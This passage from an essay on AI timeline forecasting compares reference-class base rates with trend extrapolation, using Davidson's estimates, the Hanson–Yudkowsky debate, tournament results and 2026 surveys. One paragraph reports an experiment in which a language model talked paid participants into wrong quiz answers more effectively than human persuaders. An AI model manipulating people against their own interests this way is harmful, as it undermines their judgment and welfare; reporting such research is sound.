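| Reference class | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible goals of a serious scientific field | At least 1% | At least 7% | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | At most 9% | At most 33% | Some |
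| Other exciting technologies in development | At most 9% | At most 33% | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 6% | 25% | Least |

Steam engines and calculators don't appear as individual cases. Davidson gave limited weight to the class of transforming technologies because it has only two members, the farming and industrial revolutions. The class of ambitious goals avoids one of the faults in the everyday list, because each member is something people were trying to achieve.

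The definition of an attempt affected the forecast almost as much as the classes did. Davidson's central estimate for the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted calendar years and 8% when he counted researchers' work. It was 15% when he counted computing power, which was growing so fast that many more attempts would fit into the same years. He averaged these approaches, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and estimated 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%. His estimate for 2100 was 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%.

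The full report's reviewers, who included Hájek and Hanson, proposed many other classes. Davidson accepted that different people would have reached different numbers. He also left out how good AI systems already were and how quickly they were improving, so that readers could adjust for these afterwards.

The years since show how much that adjustment matters. Adding six more years without AGI to the calendar version of his model lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from about 4% to 2.6%. Over those same years, AI systems that could barely complete a short programming task gave way to agents that can finish a week of skilled software work about half the time, by METR's estimate. The person in isolation would have heard only that AGI had still not arrived, and the model counts a near miss the same as any other failure.

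Forecasters inside the AI companies base their forecasts almost entirely on recent progress. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* sceptically quotes Anthropic's March 2025 forecast that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Davidson defines AGI differently, so his forecasts aren't strictly comparable with Anthropic's, but they would be far apart whichever of his four classes he used. They differ mostly because Davidson and Anthropic give different weight to how AI works and its recent record.

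### Using a base rate to end an argument

Yudkowsky's essay mainly criticizes the habit of announcing that the outside view gives a particular answer and then treating any further argument about AI as self-deception. He calls this a conversation-halter because people who do it are telling others to stop offering reasons.

He accepts that stopping is sometimes right, and describes experiments in which it was. In one, people asked to plan their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who made no detailed plans expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before on average. In another, Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they said they usually did. In such cases people predict better if they recall what happened last time and ignore the reasons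 why this time will be different.

That advice is sound because the next essay resembles the earlier ones as closely as they resemble each other, and the same student is putting it off. Yudkowsky doubts that the advice applies to Hanson's growth modes, which are few and differ from self-improving AI in far more ways than one essay differs from another.

Hanson replied in the comments that the charge was unfair, since he had spent more time than most on Yudkowsky's arguments. He described inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum, and asked how well other people had done using the concepts "intelligence" and "self-improving". Another commenter added that predicting an argument will be weak is different from refusing to hear it. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson usually didn't try to end discussion, but objected to a passage suggesting that people who rely on inside views do so to show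 off.

Freitas-Groff answers the objection by using reference classes to begin a discussion, in which one picks a starting figure and then adjusts it for whatever is special about AI. He also thinks "reference class tennis" is less hopeless than it sounds, because some classes are more plausible than others and the spread of estimates from them indicates a reasonable range.

His reply is a good one for anybody who does adjust the starting figure. But that figure has to be informative, and when the plausible classes run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, the forecast will depend mostly on the adjustment. The shopping and essay experiments don't help here, because they show that people are too optimistic about their own plans. No experiment has shown that forecasters who compared a new technology with earlier machines did better than forecasters who studied how it worked.

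### Scoring the old machines

The three features that might take a machine outside the record give a forecaster a way to set the weights. For each old machine, one can ask whether it had the feature:

| Machine | Skill carries over to new tasks | Acts without step-by-step direction | Does the work of improving itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | No | No, though a governor can hold its speed | No |
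| Calculator | No | No | No |
| Chess program | No, though AlphaZero's training method worked for three games | Only within a game | Partly, since AlphaZero learned by playing itself |
| AI agent in 2026 | Partly, most clearly where success is easy to check | Yes, towards a goal that a person set | Partly, since people still direct the research |

The entries for AI agents don't show how much performance varies between tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes systems that often complete enormous programming jobs when a computer can check the result. It suggests that the jobs they can do with 90% reliability are much shorter.

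Engines and calculators have nearly identical rows in the table, so a forecaster who has already considered engines learns very little from calculators, however different the machines look. The chess program is the most informative of the three because it chose its own moves and, in AlphaZero's case, taught itself to play. It still falls short of the AI agent in the first two columns. In the third, AlphaZero got better only at the game it was playing, while AI agents help with the research that produces new models.

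The old machines should be given very little weight in predicting whether AI will stay narrow. They should be given somewhat more in predicting whether people will keep setting its goals, since people set the goals for all four machines.

A forecaster who wants to use past machines could work as follows:

1. Write down the outcome and a date. "AI stays a tool" is too vague, but "by 2030, companies let AI systems choose which products to develop" is something that people could check.
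2. Choose cases by what they were when people built them, and include attempts that failed.
3. Group together the cases that turned out as they did for the same reason, and count each group once.
4. For each group, check whether AI shares that reason. If it doesn't, give the group little weight for this outcome, even if it deserves more for another.
5. Include at least one class that points the other way, and take the weighted average.
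6. Change the weights as evidence about AI comes in, and don't count two similar test results as if they were independent.
7. Vary each weight and each rate to see which of them moves the answer most, and spend the remaining effort on that one.

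## How forecasts that relied on precedent have turned out

Enough AI forecasts have passed their target dates to compare forecasters who relied on precedent with those who set it aside. Both groups have made large mistakes, mostly on different kinds of questions.

### Two famous forecasts that set the record aside

In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. No machine had come close to this, so he was relying on what programs had recently begun to do, such as proving theorems in logic. But in 1985 no computer could clean a hotel room or hold an ordinary conversation, let alone run a business.

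Geoffrey Hinton made a narrower forecast in 2016, when he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still employ many radiologists. In 2025 American training programmes offered about 1,200 places in radiology, more than ever. That year Hinton told The New York Times that he had been thinking only of image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

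His forecast combined a claim about capability with advice about jobs. Programs did get good at finding particular problems in scans, but radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Someone who knew how railways had affected horses would have expected demand for radiologists to hold up as long as software did only part of their work.

People remember these two forecasts because they failed so clearly. A list of famous mistakes leaves out the bold forecasts that succeeded, so it can't show how often bold forecasts fail. A fairer test would have many people write down probabilities in advance.

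### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The rest were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. Superforecasters are usually trained to start from a base rate and adjust it.

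The participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them over four stages. The organisers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good written explanations. For questions that nobody could score for decades, they rewarded people for correctly predicting what the other participants would say.

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

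| Test | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best school pupils, with six problems that require full proofs. In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, three people produced OpenAI's attempt, having started only a few months earlier.

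By then the result surprised specialists much less than it would have in 2022. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model already on sale, solved one medium-difficulty problem from the same contest when given four tries, and came fairly close on two easier ones. Forecasters had therefore mostly misjudged progress in the three years before the contest.

A bet on the same event shows how to turn such probabilities into a score. In early 2022 Paul Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of olympiad gold by 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano proposed that if AI succeeded, people who had trusted the two men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano (16 ÷ 8). If it failed, they should trust Christiano 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (92 ÷ 84). Each ratio compares the probabilities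 the two men gave to the actual outcome.

By the same rule, the olympiad result favours the tournament's experts over its superforecasters by 8.6 ÷ 2.3, or 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four tests gives about 65 to 1, but that assumes the tests are independent. Much the same progress in language models raised the scores on all four, so the experts' real advantage is far smaller.

### How far base rates were to blame

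Some teams cited past failures as a reason for doubt. In the explanations that Hadshar collected for the longer-range AI questions, one team noted that AI had missed its forecast dates before, and another that AI experts had a record of extreme optimism. Simon's prediction is an example. But a base rate of failed predictions is a poor guide to a test score because it includes no information about how quickly scores are rising.

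Relying on base rates can't explain the whole error. The experts had no particular training in base rates, and on average they too gave the actual results less than a one-in-four chance. At most, reliance on base rates explains why the superforecasters were less accurate than the experts.

The same caution helped superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and experts 600,000. Both groups expected far too much progress, but the superforecasters were closer each time.

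Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individually, forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

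Forecasters who rely on precedent can either assume no change or extend the trend. As the chess forecasts showed, these two methods give very different answers when something is improving quickly.

### Extending the trend

A later survey suggests that extending the trend works well for AI test scores over short periods. Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast how AI would do in 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were hardly typical. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes:

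| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
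| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

A forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate on all five tests. The starting scores make the forecasters look slightly better than they were, because OpenAI's o3 appeared while the survey was open and had already reached 24% on FrontierMath. People who expected human-level machines soon were no more accurate than people who expected them later, so a good record over one year is weak evidence that anyone's longer forecasts are accurate.

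Revenue is an exception. It grew about 4.8-fold from its true level at the end of 2024, faster than the yearly doubling or tripling that many forecasters seem to have assumed would continue.

Over longer periods, extending a trend can go badly wrong. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives the example of the historian Henry Adams, who applied the doubling rate of coal production to human thought and concluded in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

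### Can AI outpredict trained people?

Narayanan and Kapoor made one of the few predictions from the tool view that people can score. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes them as predicting that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. To prove them wrong, AI has to do clearly better than a good team, not just match it.

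So far it is a draw. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of the best AI forecasting programs with a team of professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the AI team's average score per question, where zero means equal and a negative number means that the professionals won:

| Period | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
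| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last gap is far too small to show which team was better. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. But four of the ten professionals still beat every program.

Other comparisons also put AI close to the best people:

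- **ForecastBench.** This test includes questions that a computer generates from statistics, such as share prices, and questions from prediction markets. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.
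- **The Metaculus Cup.** People took the first two places in spring 2026, and a program from the company Preseen came third. A different program was leading the summer contest on August 20, according to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

Good Judgment, the superforecasters' company, disputes the first result in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts all date from 2024. The company has an interest in the matter, but the objection is fair, and the institute admits that its statistical adjustment for this gets less reliable with time. The Metaculus comparison avoids the problem because people and programs answer new questions in the same season.

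It also avoids a flaw in several earlier claims that AI had beaten superforecasters. Those claims relied on questions whose answers were already known, and *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the outcome can leak into such tests.

The next year or two should show whether AI forecasting stops improving near the human level. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to, because they think good forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. Alexander, in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, puts the odds at about 70 to 30 against them. He describes a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models of sports results and film takings by only 3% to 6%. This seems to support a low limit, though sports results are unusually hard to predict because leagues try to keep teams evenly matched.

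He then makes three rough guesses at how good AI could get, based on earlier improvements in forecasting and on chess. On a scale where professionals score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100, the guesses range from 56 to 85. In his example, a prediction market gives a 50% chance to an event that will in fact happen, and the improved AI would on average give it between 54% and 62%. That difference could make an investor a lot of money but might hardly matter to a voter. Narayanan and Kapoor would need to say how large a lead counts as meaningful before anyone could settle the question.

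Their prediction about persuasion is harder to test, since researchers can't ethically talk volunteers into seriously harming themselves. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came fairly close in a 2025 experiment that paid people for correct quiz answers. A language model was better at talking them into wrong answers than human persuaders who were paid for succeeding. This counts against the prediction, but the human persuaders were untrained, and giving up a small quiz payment does little harm to one's interests. The 2025 survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' persuasion risk from medium to high. The median forecaster gave this a 40% chance, but OpenAI dropped the category that April, so nobody could score the forecast.

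### Scoring Hanson and Yudkowsky

The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky also set reliance on past patterns against reasoning about how AI would work. In 2023 one reader tried to score its predictions. To avoid picking only good or bad ones, the reader used a single source, the collected debate, which runs to about 700 pages and includes material up to 2013. Most of the debate's main claims are about superhuman AI, so the reader looked for predictions made in passing on which the next fifteen years had produced strong evidence.

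A scorer who compared Hanson's and Yudkowsky's forecasts concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, though the result could range from a tie to a clear win for him depending on how the topics were weighted. Computing power was the strongest point in his favour, because Yudkowsky had expected clever design to matter far more than hardware, and modern AI has needed enormous amounts of hardware. The scorer also concluded that Hanson's policy of using concepts that had worked well in earlier predictions looked like a good one.

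Readers objected to many of the individual judgments. Some pointed out that Hanson had admired Cyc, a long-running project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand. They took this to mean he expected AI to need separate engineering for each skill, whereas language models pick up many skills from general training. Others argued that a few simple ideas had mattered more than the scorer acknowledged, or that Yudkowsky had done better overall. One reader suggested that a prediction may never have been a real forecast if people still dispute whether it came true after its time has passed.

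That last objection is the most damaging. The scorer also complained that clear predictions were hard to find in so many pages. Hanson's narrow win is weak evidence for relying on precedent, especially because his faith in Cyc did not come from economic history and his success on hardware depended little on it. The debate's main question, whether self-improving AI would take off suddenly, remains open.

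### Where forecasters stand in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters regularly. In April and May 2026 it asked about a demanding milestone, a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

1. In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The standard is how such professionals performed in 2025.
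2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human work.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, but expects it in 2047.

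The condition is easy to miss. Combining the experts' two answers gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 50%), and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. The milestone concerns only capability, so a system could meet it while people still chose all its goals.

Superforecasters seem to have changed their minds the most. In the 2022 tournament, their median date for an easier kind of advanced AI was 2060, while the median for all the experts was 2046. To qualify, a system had to pass a two-hour conversation test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems and learn an Atari game. Superforecasters are no longer the more cautious group, though the comparison is rough because the two panels differ.

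Other forecasts have moved in the same direction. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that between successive rounds of a large survey of AI researchers, the median predicted date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. If forecasters were using all the available evidence, nobody could predict which way they would revise their forecasts next. Repeated moves in one direction suggest they have been adjusting too slowly, though they could also be overreacting to a few good years, as Simon did.

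The 2026 panel may again have underestimated the pace of AI progress. It also forecast the longest METR time horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of the year, at 80% reliability instead of the usual 50%. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a model with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

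Small probabilities for distant events deserve particular suspicion. In a survey after the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because the longer period includes the shorter one.

### Which questions precedent answered well

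Precedent was a good guide where physical equipment or institutions had to change. Forecasters who relied on it would have had reason to doubt that green hydrogen would be cheap by 2024 or that hospitals would have no radiologists by 2021. It was a poor guide to what AI systems could do, at least when forecasters relied on past failures or slow progress. Extrapolating the recent rate of improvement worked much better for predicting test scores a year ahead. AI companies' revenue is an exception, because it depends on people adopting a product and still grew much faster than forecasters expected.

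Hardly any of these forecasts were about whether machines would act without direction. The 2025 survey came closest, with a question about whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models' autonomy from low to medium. The median forecaster gave this a 65% chance, and OpenAI did raise the rating.

This evidence comes from very few cases. The tournament's four AI results largely reflect one development, the rapid improvement of language models, and the survey covers a single year of it. Forecasters who predicted fast progress have been right since 2022, but they would mostly have been wrong in the decades after 1965. In the tournament, people's accuracy on the first 38 questions also didn't correlate with how dangerous they thought AI would be by 2100, so we can't use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term view to trust.

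More of its questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%.
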